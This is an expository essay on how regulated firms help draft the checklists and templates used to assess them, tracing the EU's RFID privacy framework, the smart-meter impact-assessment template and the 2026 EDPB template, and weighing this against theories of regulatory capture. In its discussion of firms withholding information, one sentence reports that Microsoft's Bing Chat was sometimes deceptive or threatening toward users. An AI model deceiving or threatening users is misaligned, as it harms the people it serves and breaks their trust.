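# When regulated firms help design the instruments used to assess them

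## How regulated firms take part in designing assessments

Regulators often ask firms to help design the checklists, templates and tests used to assess them. In March 2010, for example, industry representatives gave the European Union's data protection authorities a draft method for companies to assess the privacy risks of their own use of radio tags, the small chips that let a scanner identify goods at a distance. The draft lacked a clearly defined way of assessing risk, and the authorities withheld their endorsement. The industry rewrote it, and in February 2011 the authorities endorsed the new version in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion 9/2011 on the revised Industry Proposal* (2011).

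An assessment instrument is any checklist, template, questionnaire, protocol or test used to judge a firm or its product. Regulated firms help design these instruments in medicines, banking and, more recently, AI. In each field, the question is whether their help makes the instrument more usable, less strict, or both. Usability is how easily and consistently people can apply the instrument. Strictness is how much it demands: whom it covers, what evidence a firm must supply, what counts as a pass, and what happens if a firm or product fails.

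### Writing, piloting and commenting

Firms can write the draft, try out a draft that someone else has written, or comment on one.

Firms have the most say over an assessment's structure when they write the first draft, because they choose the questions and their order, and everyone else responds to those choices. The regulator's main protection is its power to reject the result, as the European authorities did in 2010. Rejection works best against faults that are visible in the text. A question that the drafters overlooked or chose to leave out is harder to notice.

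In a pilot, firms apply a draft instrument to their own work and report back before the regulator finalizes it. Staff fill in the draft for a real product and note where they got stuck, such as on a term that two teams read differently or a figure that nobody in the company records. The regulator therefore learns what happened when firms used the draft, whereas a meeting would mostly produce opinions. A pilot also shows the participating firms how they would score at a point when the regulator can still change the scoring. If only volunteers take part, they may be better prepared than the other firms, and the pilot will then make the instrument look easier to complete than it is.

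A consultation is a set period in which anyone may send written comments on a published draft. In the United States, the law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. Counting the comments a regulator mentions would therefore overstate what commenters achieved, so it is safer to compare the draft with the final text.

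### What only the firms know

The case for involving firms rests on information asymmetry, meaning that a firm knows more about its products and processes than its regulator does. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) explains that a regulator needs to know how large a risk is, what causes it, which remedies are feasible and what they would cost before it can write a sensible rule. The firm that the rule will bind is often the best source of this information. For example, when American road-safety officials were working on a new rule after a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, they had to establish how far heat, underinflation, the tyre or the vehicle was to blame. Stephen Breyer had already observed, about an earlier tyre standard, that the experts who could settle such questions worked in the industry.

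Assessment instruments raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A regulator's questionnaire might include the question "How many people have the system's errors affected?" If the firms' logs count requests, and one person may have made fifty, each firm would guess the number of people in its own way, and the regulator could not compare their answers. An engineer at any of the firms would spot this in minutes. On this view, the firms' help removes questions that nobody can answer or whose answers are useless, so the instrument loses no useful information.

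A firm also knows more than its regulator about the facts it would rather not disclose. Coglianese and colleagues point out that firms have an incentive to share information that favours them and withhold the rest. In February 2023, for example, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI browsing assistant, found that it was sometimes deceptive or threatening. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the choices that had led to them. So when a firm tells a regulator that a question is impossible to answer, the regulator may lack the knowledge to tell whether that is true or the firm just doesn't want to answer.

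Keeping firms out does not solve this. Laurence Tai, in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that an industry pays to produce information because it expects to gain influence, so a regulator who closes off the influence also loses the information. *Regulatory capture and quality* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Coglianese and colleagues go further and think that selectively favouring an individual firm, which critics might call capture, could sometimes serve the public if the firm discloses facts that improve the rule.

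Written comments provide one test of whether firms bring superior information. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let firms overwhelm regulators with technical material. However, a firm's most useful contribution to a questionnaire may be a plain statement that its logs do not record the relevant information, which a count of citations would miss.

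### Regulatory capture and how to prove it

The rival expectation is that firms will use their role in the design to get the assessment they would like to face. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Its best-known statement is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on the article, note that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He treated rules that really hurt an industry as exceptions.

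Stigler's evidence largely showed who gained from regulation. He reported, for instance, that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since the board was created in 1938. He also found that American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

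Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to this way of reasoning. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so finding the winners cannot show why the rule exists. As a caution, they cite an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney predicted that the new federal railway commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected capture.

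Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to supply three things:

- an account of what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that and towards the industry's interest;
- action by the industry, with that intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither contact between firms and regulators nor a benefit to the industry meets any of these conditions. An industry may benefit from a mistake or from a rule that also serves the public. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* lists laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence as other possible causes of such a benefit.

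Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture sets a high bar, perhaps too high. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, calls it "exceptionally demanding" and points to a footnote in which they concede that even their best example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, falls short of full proof. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but think that finding capture where there is none is currently the more common error. For assessment instruments, intent will usually be the hardest part to prove. Comparing two versions of a checklist shows what changed, but the reasons may have been discussed only in meetings that nobody recorded.

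Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation worse than it could have been, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. A checklist that firms have weakened may therefore still be better than none.

Capture can also make rules either stricter or weaker, so a stricter test does not prove that firms failed to get what they wanted. Stigler worried mainly about rules that established firms welcome because they keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss think that recent complaints mostly concern what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. In an assessment, a large company might ask for a lower pass mark, or it might happily accept a 200-page questionnaire that its compliance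 department can complete and a ten-person rival cannot. Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's concern to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that rules written for a fast-moving technology tend to favour the largest incumbents, who are well placed to shape them.

### Four kinds of change

Arguments about whether firms weakened an instrument often go wrong because people mean different things by "weaker". *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) describes this problem in forestry certification, where researchers disagreed about whether competing schemes were growing tougher or laxer. Much of the disagreement came from measuring different things: the range of issues a scheme covers, whether its requirements are mandatory and specific, and the level of performance it sets.

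A four-part division works well for assessment instruments. The table uses invented examples about a checklist for software that sorts job applications.

| What changes | Example | What it mainly affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording or format | A plain question replaces one full of legal terms | Usability |
| Who or what is covered | Software for internal promotions no longer needs an assessment | Strictness |
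| Evidence required | A signed statement replaces the test results | Strictness |
| Pass mark or consequence | The permitted error rate rises, or failure brings a warning instead of a ban | Strictness |

Even thorough assessment questions have no effect where nobody has to answer them, but readers who focus on the questions can easily overlook gaps in coverage. The EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that this duty does not cover many systems that raise comparable concerns about fairness, such as those that companies use to manage employees.

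The forestry study shows that standards with similar wording can differ in strictness. It compared two American schemes on 48 issues between 2008 and 2016, one founded by environmental groups and the other by the industry's trade association. The two covered much the same issues, often in similar language, but the industry's scheme more often lacked a mandatory threshold. On old-growth forest, for instance, its members had to support conservation programmes but did not have to identify any old growth on their own land. Both schemes became more prescriptive over the period, but the requirements added by the environmental groups' scheme were more likely to cost firms money.

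A single revision can tighten some of an instrument's requirements and loosen others. *Inside the Velvet Glove*, a study of a sustainability programme in Canadian mining, traces how requirements that were expensive to meet became less demanding while cheap ones became more demanding. Someone who counted how many items were tightened and how many were loosened could easily have concluded that the programme was getting stricter.

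A single change can affect both usability and strictness. Suppose a regulator replaces the checklist item "describe your testing" with one that requires firms to attach the results of a named test. The new item is easier to use because firms know exactly what to send and reviewers can compare files. It is also harder to satisfy, because a firm that never ran the test can no longer pass with a well-written paragraph. If firms then persuade the regulator to accept a one-page summary, the change saves everyone time but may also remove the detail that would have exposed a bad result.

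For the same reason, the number of questions is a poor guide to how strict an assessment is. A regulator could cut a form from forty questions to ten without approving any more products, if no firm had ever failed on the thirty it dropped. It could also add twenty questions that nobody can fail while relaxing the one that decides the outcome.

### An invented example with 100 systems

In a hypothetical test of 100 AI systems, 65 have error rates below 8%, and 40 of those have error rates below 5%. A system must have an error rate below 5% to pass.

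After a pilot, firms complain that nobody understands the question "Does the system exhibit an error ratio inferior to the applicable limit of five per cent?" The regulator changes it to "Does the system get fewer than 5 in every 100 test cases wrong?" Forty systems meet the standard under either wording. If the regulator instead keeps the old wording and raises the limit to 8%, 25 more systems pass without having become any more accurate.

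Rewording a question can still change the recorded results, even when the limit on errors stays the same. Suppose ten firms whose systems make too many errors had taken "error" to mean a crash and had honestly answered yes. The regulator would have counted 50 passes under the old wording but would count 40 under the clearer one, because those ten systems would now fail.

Changing which systems are covered can raise the pass rate even if the test stays the same. Suppose the regulator exempts 20 of 100 systems, five that meet the 5% limit and 15 that do not. Of the remaining 80, 35 pass. The pass rate rises from 40% to almost 44%, and 15 systems that would have failed are no longer tested.

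If the firms had asked for the move from 5% to 8%, the numbers alone would not be enough to decide whether it was capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. That would require an account of the harm done by systems with error rates between 5% and 8%, and evidence that the firms knowingly pushed the limit away from what the public needed. The firms might have had a good reason, such as the pilot revealing that about 3% of the answers in the test's own answer key were wrong, so that a system with a true error rate of 4% could score close to 7%. The regulator could check that explanation by having independent experts review a sample of the key. If the firms were right, it could correct the key and keep the limit at 5%.

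## Privacy templates drafted by industry: radio tags and smart meters

Radio tags, or radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, send a number, and sometimes other stored data, to a nearby reader. If a tag on a coat still works after the sale, anyone with a reader can recognise the coat the next time it passes, and so follow the wearer without learning their name.

In May 2009 the European Commission recommended that companies assess such risks before deploying a tagging system. Each company would write a privacy impact assessment, a document that sets out how a system could harm people's privacy and what the company will do about it, and make it available to its national data protection authority. The Commission left the industry to develop the assessment method with other interested parties, but the method needed the endorsement of the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, which brought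 together the EU's national data protection authorities.

### The industry's first draft

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil-liberties groups, was one of the few outsiders who took part in the drafting. Its *Industry proposed RFID Privacy Impact Assessment Framework* (2010) reports that an informal working group met five times in a year, with mostly industry representatives, some people from standards bodies and very few from civil society. The industry wrote the text, and the others could comment on it after three of the five meetings. The industry sent its final proposal to the Working Party on 31 March 2010. The other members of the group received a copy on 26 April, a day before the Commission published it, and found significant changes from the last draft they had seen.

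EDRi had suggested using an established computer security method, such as the one in the German government's catalogues of IT risks, but the proposal did not adopt it. EDRi had a stake in the outcome, so its view of the process may be one-sided. Its main complaint, that the proposal did not identify any specific risk, is easier to check.

The *Industry Proposal Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications* (2010) required a company operating a tagging system to write a four-part report. The company had to describe the system, list the safeguards, explain how it informed the public and handled complaints, and conclude that the system was "ready for deployment" or "not ready for deployment". It had to record details such as who could access the data on the tags, but none of the four parts explicitly required it to write down first what might go wrong. A shop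 could therefore list encryption among its safeguards without considering whether the danger came from a thief, its own marketing department or a tag reader in the shop next door.

In the preface, the drafters wrote that an assessment should not impose a burden that would "limit European competitiveness". They also warned that too many reports on supply-chain systems might leave the authorities too little time for the systems that did affect privacy. Where the privacy implications were low, they thought "mere checklists" might be enough. Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of intent before anyone alleges capture, and the preface is written evidence that the drafters wanted light paperwork. It does not prove capture, since their point about the authorities' time was reasonable and they did propose an assessment for every system whose tags people would carry.

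In July 2010 ENISA (2010), the EU's agency for network and information security, published nine criticisms of the draft at the Commission's request. It called the draft "a very good starting point" but found that the industry had not followed a tested method for managing risk. Without a risk assessment, ENISA wrote, "one wouldn't know what to protect and from what". It also objected that the yes-or-no verdict left no room for a system that would be acceptable if the company added certain safeguards.

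Several of ENISA's criticisms were about usability. Readers had to go back and forth between sections to work out the order of the steps. The drafters used "impact" and "implications" interchangeably, and did not make clear whether a company should do the assessment early in development or just before launch. They also sorted systems into four levels, although the only decision at that stage was whether to do an assessment. ENISA found the text, which the industry controlled, both hard to follow and too undemanding, even though the usual argument for involving firms is that they will make an instrument practical.

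On 13 July 2010 the Working Party declined to endorse the draft, mainly because it lacked three things:

- a clearly defined way of assessing risk;
- consideration of tags that people carry beyond the operator's premises;
- a way to apply the Commission's principle that shops deactivate tags at the point of sale.

EDRi's *Industry RFID PIA* (2010) explains that nobody could judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate if the company had not identified the risks. The company had to consider monitoring by strangers with tag readers as well as its own, because customers would carry the tags off the premises. The Working Party insisted that shops deactivate tags by default unless the assessment found that working tags posed no likely threat to privacy.

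### What the redraft changed

The industry rewrote the text and resubmitted it on 12 January 2011. Under the new *Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications* (2011), a company describes its system, identifies the risks, matches safeguards to them and records the result. It estimates how likely and serious each risk is, then rates the risk low, medium or high. An annex gives fifteen example risks, such as a former trainee whose access card still opens doors.

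The redraft also dealt with the other two omissions. It required companies to consider what could happen if tags still worked after people had carried them away. It also included the full deactivation rule, with its exceptions for shops whose customers agree to keep the tags working and for shops whose assessments find no likely threat.

Most of these changes required companies to produce more evidence. The standard for approval also became stricter. Under the draft, a system was ready if it had "suitable practices, controls, and accountability", but the redraft allowed a company to approve a system only if no significant risks remained. In both versions, the company itself judged whether its system met the standard.

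The two versions covered nearly the same systems. Both exempted systems that handled no personal data and whose tags were not meant for individuals to carry. Both also exempted systems already in use until a significant change required a new assessment.

One change made the framework looser. In the draft, the company had to make the signed report available to the data protection authority at least six weeks before launch. The redraft kept the six weeks in a list of internal procedures, but the passage about the signed report now named the company's own privacy or security official as the recipient. A new clause also let each member state decide how authorities would get the reports, for example only on request. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party repeated the six-week rule in its opinion without mentioning the new clause. The change may not have come from the industry, since national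 governments could also have wanted that choice. But anyone who checked the redraft only for the three omissions would have missed it.

The Working Party endorsed the framework on 11 February 2011. EDRi also approved, writing in *RFID Privacy Impact Assessment Framework formally adopted* (2011) that the framework now followed a proper risk assessment method and gave "a sound basis" for assessing data protection risks. EDRi had severely criticised the draft, so its approval is good evidence that the refusal had improved the text.

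### The four levels and a tagged jacket

Before assessing any risks, a company uses a decision tree to place its system at one of four levels. The levels resemble those in the 2010 draft, but the redraft attached a specific kind of assessment to each.

| Level | The system, as the industry defined it | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | It uses no personal data, and people are unlikely to carry the tags | None |
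| 1 | It uses no personal data, but people are likely to carry the tags | Small-scale |
| 2 | It uses personal data, but the tags contain none | Full-scale |
| 3 | The tags themselves contain personal data | Full-scale |

Suppose a shop sells a jacket whose tag contains only the number 40718, and keeps no record of who bought it. In the industry's view, the number is not personal data. But a customer will carry the tag, so the system is at level 1 and the shop needs only a small-scale assessment, which follows the same steps as a full-scale one but with a narrower scope, less detail and simpler safeguards.

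The Working Party had already rejected this view in July 2010. It considered a unique number on a tag that someone carries to be personal data, even if nobody knows the person's name. If a reader at a station entrance picks up the number 40718 on Monday and again on Thursday, whoever runs the reader knows that the same jacket, and probably the same person, has come back. By this interpretation, the jacket belongs at level 2. The framework's own definitions might even put it at level 3, since the tag itself would contain personal data. The shop must do a full-scale assessment at either level.

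The choice of level also affects whether the shop has to deactivate the tag. A shop can leave tags working if its own assessment finds no likely threat to privacy, and the industry's classification allows it to reach that conclusion through the lighter assessment. The framework also allows for "natural" controls, such as the absence of readers that could track people, which makes tracking unlikely. A shop can easily check for readers at its own exits, but it knows much less about those installed by other people.

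The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party pointed out in its 2011 opinion that a system whose tags people carry would be at level 2 "in most scenarios". If so, level 1 would be nearly empty. The Working Party endorsed the framework even though the industry had kept a classification that the authorities had told it was wrong in law. The Working Party welcomed the requirement that companies do at least some assessment whenever people carried the tags, and it expected the line between small-scale and full-scale assessments to change with experience.

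However, lobbying is not the only possible explanation for the small-scale assessment. ENISA had itself suggested that the levels, if the industry kept them, could determine whether a company needed a "light" assessment or a more detailed one. The disagreement was about which systems should qualify for the light assessment.

### Smart meters and the objections of 2013

A smart meter records a household's use of electricity or gas and sends the readings to energy companies, for example every fifteen minutes. The readings can show when people get up and when the house is empty. Readings taken every two seconds can even show what a household is watching.

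In March 2012 the Commission recommended that companies assess these risks with a common template for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which is much the same as a privacy impact assessment. It asked an expert group of its Smart Grid Task Force to draft the template. The group consisted mainly of industry representatives and started from the experience with the radio-tag framework.

The Working Party had less power over the smart-meter template. The radio-tag framework had needed its endorsement, but this time the Commission only had to ask for its opinion. It got involved earlier, though. The French and British data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, observed the expert group's four workshops in 2012 on the Working Party's behalf. That October, the Working Party sent the Commission a list of improvements that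 the draft needed.

The Commission submitted the expert group's version on 8 January 2013. The Article 29 Working Party replied in April with its *Opinion 04/2013 on the Data Protection Impact Assessment Template for Smart Grid* (2013), which found the template not "sufficiently mature". The Working Party had already raised some of the faults in October.

The template's most basic fault was that it did not deal directly with harm to individuals. It measured the effects of a problem against data protection targets, such as keeping data confidential. The Working Party wanted companies to consider what could happen to people, for example if burglars used meter data to find an empty house or a supplier used it to charge some households more.

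The Working Party also found that the expert group had often confused risks with threats. For example, someone who might intercept meter readings is a threat, while the risk is the possibility that they succeed and somebody suffers as a result. Some items on the group's list of threats, such as an "insufficient logging mechanism", described missing safeguards rather than threats.

The radio-tag framework, which the Working Party had endorsed two years earlier, includes an item with the same name among its fifteen examples of risks. It also describes risks by their effect on data protection targets. The expert group probably copied both faults from that framework, which it had reason to think the authorities liked.

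The template also listed possible safeguards without matching them to risks. The Working Party gave the example of someone intercepting readings on an unprotected channel, for which encryption is the usual remedy. A company without privacy specialists would have had to make that connection itself. It was also unclear how companies should fill in the forms.

The Working Party's final and most surprising objection was that the risks and safeguards in a template drafted by industry were generic and did "not reflect industry experience on what the key concerns and best practices are". The drafting group had classed some demand forecasts as personal data when they clearly weren't. It had also failed to deal properly with data such as where someone charges an electric car and the temperature inside a home, which can reveal whether anyone is in.

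This weakens the argument that regulators should let firms write an instrument because firms know more. The Working Party noted that the energy industry had faced relatively few privacy issues before, so its representatives may have understood meters and networks well but known little about how the data could hurt people. Some of their practical knowledge may also have gone into a separate collection of "best available techniques" that the expert group was compiling. The Working Party asked the Commission to add these techniques to the template and send it the combined text for review.

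The Commission refused in May 2013. It argued that the techniques covered only meters, while the template covered the whole electricity network, and that techniques changed so quickly that the template would soon be out of date. The Article 29 Working Party's *Avis 07/2013 sur le modèle d’analyse d’impact* (2013), the French text of its second opinion, replies that some guidance was better than none and that the template would need regular revision anyway. Since it was the Commission that refused, the drafters aren't solely to blame for the template's lack of practical detail.

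### The second and third versions

For the second version, the expert group set up an editorial team, and representatives of the Article 29 Working Party answered questions at its first meeting in June 2013. The Commission submitted that version on 20 August, and in December the Working Party called it a considerable improvement. Companies now had to consider the actual effects on people, such as financial loss or discrimination. The group had also separated risks from threats, linked the threats to possible safeguards and added examples from the energy sector.

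Even in the new version, the Working Party found parts of the method confusing and asked for more guidance on the forms, ideally with completed examples. It was also concerned that companies might read the section on whether to do an assessment as leaving the decision largely to them.

The template also departed from the Commission's 2012 recommendation that companies consult their data protection authority about the assessment before processing any personal data. It advised them to consult the authority when in doubt and to send it the final report on request. One passage mentioned only the company's own data protection officer. The Working Party objected that the template could not change the recommendation, and said companies should read these passages as suggesting extra opportunities for advice. As with the radio tags, the industry had improved the method of assessment but given the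 authorities a smaller part in it than the Commission had recommended.

The Working Party still wanted quick adoption, followed by a trial on real cases in which data protection authorities could take part. The expert group finished a third version on 10 March 2014, and in October the Commission recommended a two-year test phase.

### The two-year trial

The trial started in March 2015, according to IPEN's *DPIA and PIA Guidelines*, a web page from a network of privacy engineers. The European Commission's *DPIA test phase* (2015), the official page for the trial, offers guidelines and requirements and a feedback form in a spreadsheet, but does not name the companies that took part. The Smart Grid Task Force's *Data Protection Impact Assessment Template for Smart Grid and Smart Metering systems* (2018) mentions feedback from "stakeholders" in the trial but does not name them either. This makes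 it hard to know whether the participants were typical of the industry or large companies that already had privacy departments.

A research project shows more clearly what companies could have learned from using the template. In 2017 Piatkowska, Bajraktari and colleagues, in *Tool Support for Data Protection Impact Assessment in the Smart Grid*, described software they had built around the March 2014 version and used to assess new energy services. Under the template, each item of data is scored on how easily it identifies a person. The researchers noticed that this could understate the danger when several items were stored together. For example, meter readings, a device number and a location might each score 2 out of 4, but together they may point to a single household, which might deserve a 4.

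The researchers also changed the method. The 2014 template called for companies to define "feared events", such as someone gaining illegitimate access to personal data, and to choose safeguards against them. The researchers found that the concept made it harder to trace which safeguard dealt with which threat, so they dropped it. They also added a step for checking whether a company respected people's data protection rights, since a service could be secure against hackers and still use data unlawfully.

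The expert group adopted the fourth version of the template in September 2018, after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, began to apply in May. The table compares the last two versions by the four kinds of change.

| Kind of change | March 2014 | September 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording or format | Companies described risks through "feared events" | The main headings refer to threats, severity and likelihood, and a long annex classifies the threats |
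| Who or what is covered | Companies answered questions to decide whether a service needed an assessment | Companies first check whether the GDPR or the authorities require an assessment |
| Evidence required | Companies described the data, systems, threats, safeguards and remaining risks | Companies also check the service against the GDPR's requirements |
| Pass mark or consequence | Companies reduced risks to a level they judged acceptable, and the assessment was voluntary | Companies still decide whether to accept remaining risks, but the law requires an assessment where the risk to people is likely to be high |

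The 2018 version is stricter in coverage and evidence, but the trial probably wasn't the main reason. The Smart Grid Task Force attributed the extensive update to the GDPR. Even the changes that match what the researchers had done may have come from elsewhere. For example, the Working Party had proposed a separate compliance check in December 2013, more than a year before the trial began. Without the completed feedback forms, outsiders can't tell which changes the participating companies asked for, or whether the expert group rejected any requests to make the template less demanding.

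The authorities' role had also shrunk. The Working Party had given formal opinions on the first two versions, but it received the 2018 version only "for information". The changes since 2014 were extensive enough to justify another review, especially because companies might now use the template to meet a legal duty.

### How much companies used the templates

In its April 2013 opinion on smart meters, the Article 29 Working Party reported that take-up of the radio-tag assessments had been "extremely low", according to the statistics available in member states. The deadline for the framework to take effect had passed about twenty months earlier. The Working Party thought a key reason was that no law required an assessment.

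Piatkowska and colleagues also reported that companies had not received the framework well or used it widely, but their explanation was that users had complained about a lack of guidance on the risks and safeguards specific to the technology. Neither source gives figures. Both explanations could be right, because a company with no obligation to do an assessment is especially likely to give up on a method it finds unhelpful. *The RFID PIA developed by industry, agreed by regulators*, a book chapter on the framework, was meant to present the method in more detail than the framework had room for and to help companies interpret it, which also suggests that the official text was not enough by itself.

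The framework had some influence beyond company assessments. The smart-meter group built on it, as did a BSI technical report for standards, *Information technology. Analysis of privacy impact assessment methodologies relevant to RFID*. But neither the group's work nor the report protects a customer who leaves a shop with a working tag.

The Working Party's refusal in 2010 led to the three missing elements being added to the radio-tag framework, but the industry's classification of unique numbers remained. By February 2011 the framework was nine months late, and a second refusal would have left companies with no agreed method. The authorities could reasonably prefer a framework with one bad classification to further delay. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be at most weak capture, since the public was better off with the framework than without it.

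Being able to refuse a draft also did not let the authorities make companies use the final version. The Article 29 Working Party drew this lesson in 2013, when it cited the experience with radio tags in discussing the need for mandatory assessments. The GDPR later made assessments compulsory for high-risk processing, but not the industry's templates. PANELFIT's *Is there a standardized method for carrying out a DPIA* explains that companies can choose their own method as long as it meets certain criteria, so an energy company can meet its legal duty without using the smart-meter template.

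## The European data protection template of 2026

In 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the data protection authorities have worked together since it replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018, drafted a template that any organisation can use for a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Companies commented on the draft. These roles were reversed for the earlier radio-tag and smart-meter templates, which industry groups wrote and the authorities commented on.

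### What the GDPR requires

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA* that this duty replaced a system in which organisations notified the authorities in advance. A company now assesses its own plans and must be able to show how it did so.

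Article 35(7) sets four minimum elements:

- a systematic description of what the company will do with the data, and why;
- an assessment of whether this is necessary for the purpose and proportionate to it;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures the company plans to take against those risks, including ways to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR.

Suppose a delivery company wants to track its drivers through their phones to tell customers when parcels will arrive. It has to describe the tracking and consider whether it needs to follow drivers all day or only near each address. One risk is that a manager notices a driver's weekly visit to a clinic, so the company might switch off tracking during breaks.

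If the company has a data protection officer (DPO), who monitors its compliance, it must also seek the DPO's advice. "Where appropriate", it must ask the drivers or their representatives for comment. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the company must consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases. A company that skips a required assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

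The company rates its own risks, but an authority can disagree with its ratings. Rijo cites FC Barcelona, which rated 14 of 17 risks low and was still fined under Article 35.

### What the draft adds

The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) is an 18-page form, mostly tables and tick-boxes. It covers the four elements, the DPO's advice and the views of the people affected. A company that did not ask for those views has to explain why. At the end, the company decides whether to abandon the project, consult the authority, go ahead, or go ahead once it has met certain conditions.

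Some fields go beyond the wording of Article 35(7). They require:

- metrics, requirements or thresholds for the quality of the data;
- a label for each safeguard that shows whether it is planned, partially implemented or implemented;
- an action plan for any additional safeguards, with the responsible team and timelines;
- an account of what the assessment leaves out, and why;
- the date on which a responsible official approved the assessment.

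The delivery company would have to state how accurate the phones' location data needs to be, who will build the switch that stops tracking during breaks, and by when. A company official would then have to approve the assessment. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment Explainer* (2026), a guide to filling in the form, gives a managing director and a CEO as examples of who that could be.

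The form also has separate tables for harm that can happen when a system works as intended and harm that happens when something goes wrong. A manager could notice the clinic visits even if the tracking worked perfectly, while a hacker would have to break in to steal the location records. A company that thought only about security might overlook the risk of the manager seeing the visits.

The draft largely lets the company set the standard it has to meet, because the company chooses its own scale for likelihood and severity and decides what level of risk it will accept. A footnote adds only that a risk may be unacceptable if the harm would be very severe, even if it is unlikely.

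Organisations do not have to use the template and may follow any method they like. However, the EDPB's explainer describes the template's contents as "a minimum amount of information that should always be documented". If authorities take that literally, a company that does not use the template would still have to document the same information.

### The consultation

The EDPB published the draft on 14 April 2026 in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) and accepted comments until 9 June. It said on its consultation page (2026) that it would publish the responses unaltered after screening out spam and other unauthorised submissions.

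Seven trade associations were among the respondents. Bitkom (2026) represents more than 2,300 digital companies, mostly German. BSA (2026) represents business software companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and DOT Europe represents internet companies. Banks responded through the European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation on its Template* (2026), and online advertisers through IAB Europe's *Response to the public consultation on the EDPB DPIA Template* (2026). Games companies responded through Video Games Europe's *Public Consultation on the EDPB’s DPIA template*, and 117 of the largest French companies through Afep's *EDPB template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026).

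CEDPO (2026), a confederation of associations for privacy professionals, and d.pia.lab, a research group in Brussels, also responded. These nine may not be typical of all respondents, and it is unclear whether any civil-liberties group commented.

The EDPB encouraged organisations to use the draft during the consultation and send feedback, which could have worked as an informal pilot. None of the seven trade associations reported a member's experience of filling it in for a real project, so their comments are predictions about how hard it would be to use.

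After the deadline, the law firm Hayes Solicitors reported in *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* that the EDPB was reviewing the submissions and would adopt a final version. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the responses show what changes companies wanted, but nobody can yet check the final text to see which ones the EDPB made.

### What the respondents asked for

The table sorts some of the main requests by the four kinds of change.

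| Kind of change | Request | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording or format | Add tick-boxes and software (Bitkom), a completed example (European Banking Federation) or a glossary (d.pia.lab) | Easier to use |
| Who or what is covered | Let companies stop partway if the risk turns out to be limited (Afep) | Less strict |
| Who or what is covered | List the changes that should prompt a company to review or redo its assessment (CEDPO) | Stricter |
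| Evidence required | Delete the data-quality section (Bitkom, European Banking Federation) | Less strict |
| Evidence required | Leave out the details of the action plan (Bitkom, DOT Europe) | Less strict |
| Evidence required | Assess each of people's data protection rights separately (Bitkom) | Stricter |
| Pass mark or consequence | Drop routine approval by top executives (Bitkom) | Less strict |
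| Pass mark or consequence | Give criteria for when a risk is acceptable (d.pia.lab) | Clearer, and possibly stricter |

Some of the requests about format conflicted. Bitkom wanted clear tick-boxes, but the European Banking Federation complained that the draft already had elements of a box-ticking approach. DOT Europe wanted free text instead of rigid tables. Tick-boxes make answers easier to compare but leave less room to explain an unusual risk.

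Respondents found the data-quality section unclear but proposed different remedies. CEDPO asked for an explanation with examples, which would make the section easier to use without removing any evidence. Video Games Europe wanted to limit the section to "relevant" metrics. Bitkom wanted to delete it, arguing that such metrics often have no inherent link to the risks people face.

If a phone's location is sometimes 200 metres out, one of the delivery company's drivers could get into trouble for a stop that never happened. Under Video Games Europe's wording, the question would still apply to this company and others could skip a pointless calculation, but each company would decide for itself what was relevant.

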